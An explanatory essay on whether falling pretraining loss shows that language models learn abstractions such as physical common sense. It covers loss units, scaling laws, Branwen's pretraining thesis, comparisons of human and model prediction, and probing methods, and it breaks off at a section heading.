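# Does lower pretraining loss mean a language model has learned abstractions such as physical common sense and causal structure?

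## What pretraining loss measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers make one by pretraining a neural network. They run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to each next piece of text. This process lowers the pretraining loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next piece of text, measured on writing like its training data. A lower loss means the model predicts such writing better.

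Loss has fallen smoothly as developers have added data and computing power, and over the same years language models have gained abilities that nobody programmed into them, such as arithmetic and translation. People disagree about how closely the two are connected. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's model GPT-3, argues that a model can lower its loss only so far by learning shallow patterns, and that the last reductions require it to learn, for example, that ice cream freezes in a freezer or that a character who has died stays dead.

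### From a sentence to a number

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a list of 50,257 tokens. Their corpus (the text a model trains on) was 96 gigabytes of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which the tokenizer split into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

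At every position the model outputs a probability for each token on the list, and these probabilities add up to one. Only the probability of the token that really followed enters the loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and q is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it. Statisticians call this quantity the cross-entropy. Take the sentence "The lake froze overnight." and suppose that a model gives its five tokens these probabilities (invented figures, for easy arithmetic):

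| Token | Probability given the text before it | −log₂ (bits) | −ln (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| lake | 1/1,024 | 10 | 6.93 |
| froze | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| overnight | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Whole sentence | 1/8,388,608 | 23 | 15.94 |

The loss on the sentence is the total divided by five, or 4.6 bits per token. Over 40% of it comes from "lake", because a sentence that opens with "The" can continue in thousands of ways. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each token, not on how it computes that probability. The 5 bits for "froze" would therefore be the same whether the model has something like a concept of water turning to ice or has only learned that "lake" and "froze" often appear together.

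### Nats, bits, perplexity and bits per character

Researchers report the same loss in several units. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 4.6 bits per token is 3.19 nats per token. The Interconnects newsletter article *How scaling changes model behavior* explains bits as the number of yes-no questions needed to reach the right answer. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss. For this loss, it is 2 to the power 4.6, or equally *e* to the power 3.19, which is about 24. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.

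Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives bits per character. The example sentence has 25 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so its 23 bits come to 0.92 bits per character. This unit is useful because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer cuts "overnight" into "over" and "night", and the sentence keeps the same probability, the total is still 23 bits. But there are now six tokens instead of five, so the loss per token drops from 4.6 to 3.8 bits with no improvement in prediction. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports its results in bits per character. Others use bits per byte, which is nearly the same for English because an ordinary letter takes up one byte.

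Converting loss per token to loss per byte for a whole corpus requires only the average token length. In the 96-gigabyte corpus above, a token averages about 4.2 bytes. A loss of 3 nats per token on that text would equal 4.33 bits per token, or 1.03 bits per byte, and would correspond to a perplexity of 20.

The choice of corpus matters as much as the tokenizer, because the loss is an average over every token in the corpus, and a comma counts as much as the murderer's name in a detective novel. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their web-trained models on books and Wikipedia, the loss stayed a roughly constant distance from the loss on web pages as both fell. Such averages can still hide uneven progress within a corpus. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses 255 models, trained for the purpose, to compare kinds of text separately, including regional varieties of English. It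 distinguishes a model's initial disadvantage on one kind of text from the rate at which it improves there.

### Entropy and excess loss

No predictor can reach zero loss, because the beginning of a text does not fully determine what follows. Suppose a story reads "She rolled the die and got a", and the next word is equally likely to be any number from one to six. A perfect predictor gives each number a probability of 1/6 and has an average loss of 2.58 bits, which is the entropy at this position. A model that gives "six" a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/10 has an average loss of 2.93 bits. The 0.35 bits above the entropy are its excess loss.

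*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same split for text in general, as an exact identity:

cross-entropy = entropy of the next token given its context + average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Anything a model learns, whether about grammar or the physical world, can lower the loss only by reducing this second term.

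The entropy is hard to determine. It depends on how much of the preceding text a predictor can use, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that it falls as a power law as the context grows. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody has a perfect predictor of human writing. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues could say only that the entropy had to be above zero and that their models showed no sign of approaching it.

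More recent estimates extrapolate from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes. Under the same conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682. If the floor is right, about 7% of Kimi's loss and 13% of DeepSeek's is excess. But the study also tries higher floors, up to 0.638, at which Kimi would have no excess loss. So even though we can measure a current model's loss to several decimal places, we don't know even roughly how much of it better prediction could still remove.

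### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Kaplan and colleagues established the regularity across models of up to 1.5 billion parameters: each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and popularised the version that most later work uses:

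L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

The predicted loss of a model with p parameters, trained on d tokens, is the sum of a floor and two penalties. The floor e represents the entropy of the text. The penalty for having a limited number of parameters is a/p^i, and the penalty for training on a limited amount of text is b/d^k. Both penalties shrink as p and d grow, but ever more slowly. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have already trained. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained e = 1.69 nats per token, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, i = 0.34 and k = 0.28.

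For Chinchilla, the paper's own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token (2.79 bits, a perplexity of 6.9). Only 0.25 nats of that is excess loss. With the same exponents, ten times as much compute, split optimally between parameters and data, removes about 30% of the excess, or about 0.07 nats from Chinchilla's level.

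The floor changes with the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and obtained a floor of about 1.87 nats instead of 1.69. Some of the difference may be because the fit forced i and k to be equal.

The two founding papers disagreed about how to use additional computing power. For ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, supports Hoffmann's result and attributes Kaplan's to extrapolation from training runs that had not converged. It adds that Hoffmann's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for lowering training loss with a fixed amount of computing power. Developers now often train small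 models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run, so a small model can have the same loss as a much larger one trained on less text.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it is still an open question why the loss follows a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* proposes one answer. It derives the exponent for data from how fast the entropy falls with longer context and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, both of which can be measured in text.

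### How far the fitted laws can be trusted

Recent work suggests that scaling laws are more general than they seemed in 2022, but also harder to estimate reliably. Lourie and colleagues trained thousands of small models, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate). When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Many earlier studies may therefore have failed to find scaling laws at small scale because their models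 were poorly tuned.

Even a well-tuned law does not determine the floor, e. When the same researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of e varied greatly.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a related problem in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for other values of the constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power used in the set. The computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least favourable curves. The flatness of the curves accounts for part of this difference, because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in computing power.

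Forecasts of the loss itself can still be very accurate. *About Delphi* describes a family of models that Marin, an open research community, trained with a single recipe. Before training the largest, with 25 billion parameters, the team published a forecast of its final loss based on runs with 300 times less computing power. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasting methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149, about twice the improvement Chinchilla would have gained from ten times the computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts less accurately the further it extrapolates. Delphi's forecasts seem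 to have succeeded more because of the careful, uniform recipe than because of the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

These forecasts all predict loss. The formula has no term for arithmetic, physical common sense or keeping track of who is alive in a story. With Hoffmann's constants, the formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only about 0.06 nats below that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and a similar computing budget. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher that the formula could not have predicted. *The Scaling Hypothesis* itself treats the fall in loss and the capabilities gained with each further step as separate matters, and Interconnects says it is unclear how lower loss translates into capabilities. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities,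 but only when the models are trained on the same data.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters that developers save partway through training so that they can test the same model at several levels of loss. A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers apply after pretraining, for example to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The losses given above for Kimi, DeepSeek and Delphi are for models without post-training. A commercial assistant has been through both stages, so researchers cannot tell from its answers alone which abilities came from predicting text.

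## The argument that better prediction requires understanding

Gwern Branwen's "pretraining thesis", in the section of *The Scaling Hypothesis* headed "Why Does Pretraining Work?", connects lower loss to knowledge of the world. Writers rely on logic, cause and effect, history, and the fact that objects go on existing when nobody is looking at them, so he argues that a model that predicts their writing well enough must have learned these things too.

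### From letter frequencies to meaning

Branwen supports the thesis by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. He warns that his numbers are only illustrative. They come from his experience with char-RNNs, an older kind of network that predicts text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet; every byte seems equally likely |
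| about 5 | How common each letter is, and that a space comes every five characters or so |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to mean something, even if they are false |
| 1–2 | Pronouns, genre and other longer patterns, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |

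Later steps lower the loss by less and take longer than early ones. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but it differs from the right one by a single letter. He estimates that always choosing the correct pronoun here, rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. For a story that describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, he estimates the effect on the loss at less than ten-thousandths of a bit.

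There is some evidence that models do learn long-range patterns late. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at different context lengths during training. With little preceding text, the model soon predicted almost as well as it ever would. Its predictions from thousands of characters of context improved much more slowly. But a model can benefit from distant text without following the events in it. Scheibner and colleagues discuss the possibility that a longer context lets the model identify more precisely what sort of text it is reading, and so which words to expect.

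### "The last bits are deepest"

Branwen takes 0.7 bits per character as the human level, which is more than 0.4 bits better than a model whose text sounds human for a few sentences. He attributes the gap to everything the model still gets wrong. For example, it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", loses track of whether a person is alive, and cannot follow a dinner party where a dozen guests scheme against one another, because that requires working out what each of them wants. Correcting any one of these mistakes slightly improves prediction on only a few texts. Branwen concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence, and that ideal prediction would take "nothing less than true understanding".

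Branwen compares this with human behaviour. Most of what people do is as routine as picking up a mug of tea without dropping it, which almost everyone can do. People differ in rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison while barely changing an average over all their actions. He also reports, from his own use of language models, that the last small reductions in loss seem to improve the quality of their writing substantially.

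The idea is older than large language models. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who noted that people predicted English only about 0.2 bits per character better than simple statistical models did. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from that difference.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" (quoted in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*). He accepted that such prediction is statistics, but argued that a model can compress the statistics only by understanding what about the world produces them.

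In a talk, Sutskever connected this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. A program that produces a million descriptions of where thrown balls landed can be much shorter if it contains the laws of motion than if it lists every landing place. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the general idea the compression hypothesis. In their account, researchers infer from mathematical results about simple predictors that the simplest predictor of text must resemble a simulation of the physical world. Critics dispute whether the notions of simplicity in those results even explain why models predict new data well.

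### Four premises

Neither Branwen nor Sutskever sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need four premises:

1. What comes next in a text often depends on physical, personal and causal facts.
2. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining excess loss lies in cases that need those facts.
3. Only abstractions can predict all of these cases. Memory and surface cues cannot.
4. The training that developers actually carry out finds the abstractions.

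An abstraction here is something inside the model that represents a feature of the world and carries over to new cases. A surface cue is a word association that gives the right answer in common cases but fails in unusual ones.

The first premise is hard to dispute. After "She let go of the glass and it", the word "fell" is more likely than "rose" because glasses fall. The second premise is a much stronger claim. A model can also have higher loss because it does not know the name of a village mayor, the wording of a standard contract or how often a certain blogger uses exclamation marks. It can keep reducing its loss for a long time by learning such details.

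For the third premise, Branwen's main example is arithmetic. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising works well at first. But the web contains far more sums than that, and the stored table would have to keep growing while the method stays the same size. Eventually the simplest way to predict the sums is to add the numbers.

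The argument is harder to make for ice cream in a freezer. The words "freezer" and "freeze" occur together so often that a model can predict nearly every ordinary sentence on the subject correctly from that association alone. Knowing what a freezer does improves its predictions only when a text departs from the usual pattern, for instance when someone unplugged the freezer a week ago.

The fourth premise is that neural networks are "lazy", as Branwen puts it, and adopt superficial solutions first because these are the quickest to learn. If the model, the data or the computing power is too small, training ends with those solutions. With enough of all three, he expects more general solutions to replace them, perhaps suddenly. This account of how networks learn is a conjecture, and the essay doesn't prove it.

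### The limit, marginal and correlational claims

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and they need different premises.

The limit claim is that a model with the lowest possible loss must have the abstraction, or something that produces the same predictions. This follows almost directly from the definition of loss, because excess loss is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose two stories are identical except that the freezer works in the first and is broken in the second. If "froze" is a more likely continuation of the first story, a perfect predictor must give it a higher probability there. This conclusion depends only on premise 1. Premise 3 is needed to show that the predictions come from an abstraction rather than, say, an impossibly large table of memorised answers. Premises 2 and 4 are not needed, because the claim assumes a perfect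 predictor.

The limit claim is therefore sound, but it applies to a model that nobody has built. It doesn't necessarily extend to models whose average loss is very near the minimum, because such a model can still be wrong about every instance of something rare.

The marginal claim is that any given drop in loss shows that a model has gained some abstraction. It requires all four premises, with the second in its strictest form. If some of the excess loss comes from something other than missing abstractions, a drop may come from reducing that part. For example, a model that learns the names of a few thousand more footballers will predict sports pages better without any new understanding of sport.

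The weaker, correlational claim is that among models trained in similar ways, those with lower loss tend to have more abstractions. It holds if a typical drop in loss comes partly from cases that depend on facts about the world, and if training often produces the abstractions for those cases. Researchers can test this claim directly by comparing models, without settling any of the premises.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, made an early comparison of loss with task performance. It raises the concern that lower loss might come "only from modeling spurious details" of the training text. To address this, it reports tests of eight models of increasing size on a wide range of language tasks, in which models with lower loss performed consistently better. These results support a correlation between loss and test scores, but they are weaker evidence that the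 models learned abstractions, because surface cues can also raise scores.

### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but writes that it never convinced him. It felt to him like a magic trick that turns some information theory and a human benchmark into intelligence. He compares it to AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal intelligent agent, which solves artificial intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe.

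His more specific doubts mostly concern premise 4. Logical reasoning might affect text so little that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. Models might have to be vastly larger than anyone could build, or they might stop improving without a different architecture. He also worries that a model could keep improving its surface predictions indefinitely, "absorbing more and more literal data and facts", without ever learning anything deeper. That last possibility counts against premise 2, since loss would keep falling while understanding did not increase.

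What changed his mind was GPT-3, which could do arithmetic, translate and learn new tasks from a few examples after training only to predict text. So in the end, his case for the fourth premise rests on what a trained model could do. He admits that, as far as he knows, nobody had predicted quantitatively when these abilities would appear, and that he doesn't know what a further drop in loss would bring. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this makes the stronger form of the scaling hypothesis impossible to falsify.)

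### How much lower GPT-3's loss was

Branwen connects GPT-3's new abilities with a drop in loss. He puts the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concludes that the loss halved. But the two numbers seem to be in different units.

He obtained the first by taking GPT-2's perplexity, about 10, and calculating log₂(10) = 3.32, which is in bits per token. The second comes from a formula fitted to OpenAI's training runs:

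2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

Here 3,640 is the amount of computation used to train GPT-3, in petaflop/s-days (one is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second completes in a day). The result is almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues report their losses in nats and their formula for predicting loss from computation gives about 1.76 for the same amount. Their formula for model size also gives 2.30 nats for a model as large as GPT-2, which is the natural logarithm of 10 to two decimal places.

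The loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73 nats, or from 3.32 to 2.50 bits, a drop of about 25% in either unit. This comparison is approximate because the two losses may not come from the same test text.

The correction barely weakens the argument. GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Branwen thought, which fits his view that small reductions in loss can matter a great deal. But the correction does affect his projection for a successor with 1,000 times the computing power. He estimated that its loss would be 1.24 and presented this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In consistent units, the step would be slightly larger, a 28% reduction in loss.

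### Where the human figure comes from

The benchmark of 0.7 bits per character has bigger problems. Estimates of this kind go back to Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which a subject guessed a text letter by letter, trying each letter until it was right. The text used only 26 letters and the space. Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and when the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times.

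A record of guesses shows which letter the subject thought most likely, but not how likely. Shannon could therefore calculate only a range for the entropy of the text, from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. According to *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the lower bound would be the true entropy if the subject always faced a set of equally likely letters, sometimes one, sometimes two or three. The upper bound would be the true entropy if every position in the text were equally uncertain. Neither condition holds. Positions differ in uncertainty, for example, because the first letter of a word is harder to guess than the rest.

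These bounds also describe how predictable the text is, and a person may do considerably worse than a perfect predictor. Branwen arrived at 0.7 by rounding down from several published estimates of the entropy of English, because he thought such experiments underestimate how well people predict text. He may be right, but 0.7 is a judgement, and nobody has measured a person predicting text that well.

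When researchers have tried to measure people's predictions more directly, the results have been higher. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 to 1, so that their winnings revealed how confident they were. Someone who knew the true probabilities and bet accordingly would end up with a capital S after n bets that gives the entropy:

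entropy = (1 − (1/n) · log₂₇ S) · log₂ 27

If the capital does not grow (S = 1), the estimate is 4.75 bits, the same as for random letters. The 12 subjects each spent about five hours on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography. They averaged 1.59 bits per character, and the best scored 1.29. More recently, *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) used an online guessing game to estimate about 1.20 bits for Ukrainian, close to the 1.22 bits that a 2019 experiment found for English. Both experiments had trouble with cheating and inattentive players, and more careful measurements would probably give lower numbers.

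### Models that have already passed it

By Branwen's figure, language models reached the human level some time ago. Hoffmann and colleagues report a loss of 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla on the web pages in the Pile, a large collection of texts for training and testing models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists GPT-3 at 0.624 on another set of web pages, so even in 2020 GPT-3 was not missing 0.4 bits on text of that kind.

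We should be careful with this comparison because the texts are so different. Chinchilla's loss on other parts of the Pile ranges from 0.337 for computer code to 1.111 for mathematics problems. Shannon's text was a single biography without punctuation or capital letters, and his subject knew at most 100 preceding letters, far fewer than models are usually given. Scheibner and colleagues tested four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and found that their loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and kept falling up to about 10,000 characters.

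Still, a model can beat people on average without predicting every string as well as they do. It can be much better at the many tokens that depend on spelling, phrasing and names, and still be worse at the few that depend on whether a character is dead. Branwen treats these two conditions as one when he asks how anyone could deny that a model understands everything if it had a loss below 0.7 and predicted every string as well as a person.

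### Testing people and models on the same text

A fair comparison of people and models requires both to predict the same text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two such experiments with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses. At each position they named the token they thought most likely to come next, and the website showed them the right one. They were correct 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was correct 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

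Part of this gap may exist because people are not used to predicting tokens that are fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the total. They could not tell how much of the change was due to the fragments, because excluding fragments also removes many rare names, which models know much better than people do.

The second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens. One was the real next token, y, and the other, x, came from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for which was real. If someone thinks x is r(x, y) times as likely as y, then that person's probability for the real token is

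h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. The researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of them. People came out worse than GPT-2-small. This result is less certain than the first, because it covers only 120 positions in the text and penalises people heavily for poorly calibrated probabilities. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand.

Shlegeris and colleagues also examined a claim, which Branwen cites with reservations, that people have a perplexity of 12 on a standard set of sentences. In the original study, people only rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings and losses of some weak models and extended it far beyond the data. Branwen relied partly on this number when he guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a person. He then used that guess to calculate that matching people would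 take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power.

GPT-2 could predict text better than people who write much more coherently than it does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and predicting are different tasks. A person can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to all of them. Predicting web pages also takes a lot of miscellaneous knowledge, possibly more than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that models may have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

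These experiments make the marginal claim harder to believe. If a small model can predict better than a person while understanding less, then much of the available improvement must come from something other than the kind of understanding Branwen describes. The experiments don't refute the limit claim, because people are far from perfect predictors. They also don't refute the correlational claim, because it compares only models trained in similar ways.

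He has since raised this problem himself in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), where he asks why even tiny models predict tokens better than people do, yet perform far worse on benchmarks and in the real world. He writes that training on prediction clearly works, but that something is missing from "the simple story we tell about it". He suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter most, and asks how they do it.

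## What it means for a model to have an abstraction

Lower loss is hard to interpret because word association and knowledge of freezers usually lead to the same prediction, as the freezer example shows. To tell them apart, we need a more precise definition of abstraction.

An abstraction is a variable or rule inside the model that stands for a feature of the world, contributes to predictions, and still works in cases unlike the training text. For the ice cream, it could be a variable with the values "frozen" and "melted" that changes as the story goes on. This variable would have to be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text, because the parameters stay fixed after training. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage in machine learning. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that people in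 the field often call any activations a "representation".

Memorised text does not meet the definition. A model that has stored the sentence "The ice cream froze in the freezer" can complete that sentence, but the stored text helps little with a reworded version. A surface cue, such as the association between "freezer" and "freeze", covers more cases because it applies to any text containing "freezer". But an abstraction depends on the temperature rather than the word, so it also works for a cold balcony or a broken freezer.

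An abstraction is also much less than a full world model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that a world model must include the principles that govern how things change as well as a record of their current state. A language model could track whether ice cream is frozen without connecting this to heat or electricity.

### Variants of the ice cream sentence

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that ice cream in a freezer will "melt". Word association can correct this mistake, partly because "freezer" and "freeze" share a stem, but it may also have caused the mistake, since "ice cream" often occurs near "melt".

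Suppose a story begins "Tom put the soft ice cream in the freezer" and ends "By evening it was". The following variants separate the word from the fact:

| Story | Correct prediction | Prediction from the word "freezer" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Soft ice cream goes into a working freezer | frozen | frozen |
| The freezer has been unplugged for a week | melted | frozen |
| Tom carries a frozen tub out of the freezer into a warm kitchen | melted | frozen |
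| Water replaces the ice cream, and the freezer works | frozen | frozen |
| Water replaces the ice cream, and the freezer has been unplugged for a week | liquid | frozen |
| Tom leaves the soft ice cream on a balcony at −20°C | frozen | none |

If a model predicts that ice cream left in an unplugged freezer is still frozen, it is probably relying mostly on the word "freezer". Predicting that the ice cream has melted is weaker evidence of an abstraction than it seems, because stories about power cuts often mention both unplugged freezers and melted food. A better test would add a case in which the ice cream was frozen when someone unplugged the freezer a minute ago. The ice cream should still be frozen, even though the word "unplugged" suggests melting.

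The example of carrying the tub out has a similar weakness, since the phrase "out of the freezer" often comes before mentions of melting. A model that gets this example wrong has a more basic problem, because it doesn't distinguish being in a freezer from having left it.

If the freezer works, replacing ice cream with water is a weak test, because a model can predict "frozen" from the word "freezer" alone. The replacement can still help explain an error. If a model predicts "melted" for ice cream and "frozen" for water, the association between "ice cream" and "melt" is a likely cause. Water in an unplugged freezer is a harder test, because the water was never frozen and a model that has only learned to expect "melted" after "unplugged freezer" will be wrong.

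A model could get any one of these variants right by relying on a surface cue, but it would need another cue for each new variant. A model that represents temperature as a variable can handle all of them by combining that variable with the starting state.

### Correct behaviour on minimal pairs

Two texts form a minimal pair if they differ in one detail that reverses the correct prediction. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, vary both the context and the sentence that follows it. In one of their items, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. A model with the relevant knowledge should satisfy two inequalities:

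P("The piano is right of Ali" | turns left) > P("The piano is right of Ali" | turns right)

P("The piano is left of Ali" | turns right) > P("The piano is left of Ali" | turns left)

Each inequality compares a sentence only with itself, so a model gains nothing from one of the sentences being more common in its training text.

This design shows that the context shifts the prediction in the right direction, but the prediction can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives "frozen" a probability of 70% and "melted" 5% when the freezer works, and 60% and 10% when it is unplugged. The model satisfies both inequalities, yet it still gives "frozen" six times the probability of "melted" when the freezer is unplugged.

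Surface cues in the context can also help a model answer correctly. Ivanova and colleagues found that models' accuracy, unlike people's, correlated strongly with features such as word frequency. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the abstraction either, because its output also depends on how common a word is and how many other ways there are to express the same idea. Lepori and colleagues found that models' activations often distinguished possible from impossible events more reliably than their output probabilities did.

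### Reading a property with a probe

Researchers examine activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. For the ice cream, they would run the model on thousands of stories, save its activations at the last word of each, and label each story "frozen" or "melted". They would then train the probe on some of the stories, leaving the language model unchanged, and test it on the rest.

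Harding uses probes to measure how much information activations carry about a property. If Z is the property and h the activations, this information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), just as a language model's loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the text. If half the stories end with frozen ice cream, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the ice cream is frozen.

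But the activations also carry information about the words in the story. A powerful probe could combine "unplugged" and "freezer" to compute the answer, even if the language model never did. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

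| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels nearly as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

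Selectivity is still a common check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. One possible reason is that the activations identify each word, which is part of what the control task requires.

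Whether something is frozen in the ice cream stories depends on the whole story, so giving individual words random labels would not suit them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the correct labels among whole sequences. On one two-answer task, its probes were over 99.9% accurate with the true labels and about 50% accurate with the shuffled ones. The same result on the ice cream stories would rule out a probe that succeeds by memorising. It would not rule out a probe that itself combines "unplugged" and "freezer", since that probe's accuracy would also drop to about 50% on shuffled labels. To rule that out, researchers would need to keep the probe simple and test it on stories with different wording, such as the one about the balcony.

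### Changing the property

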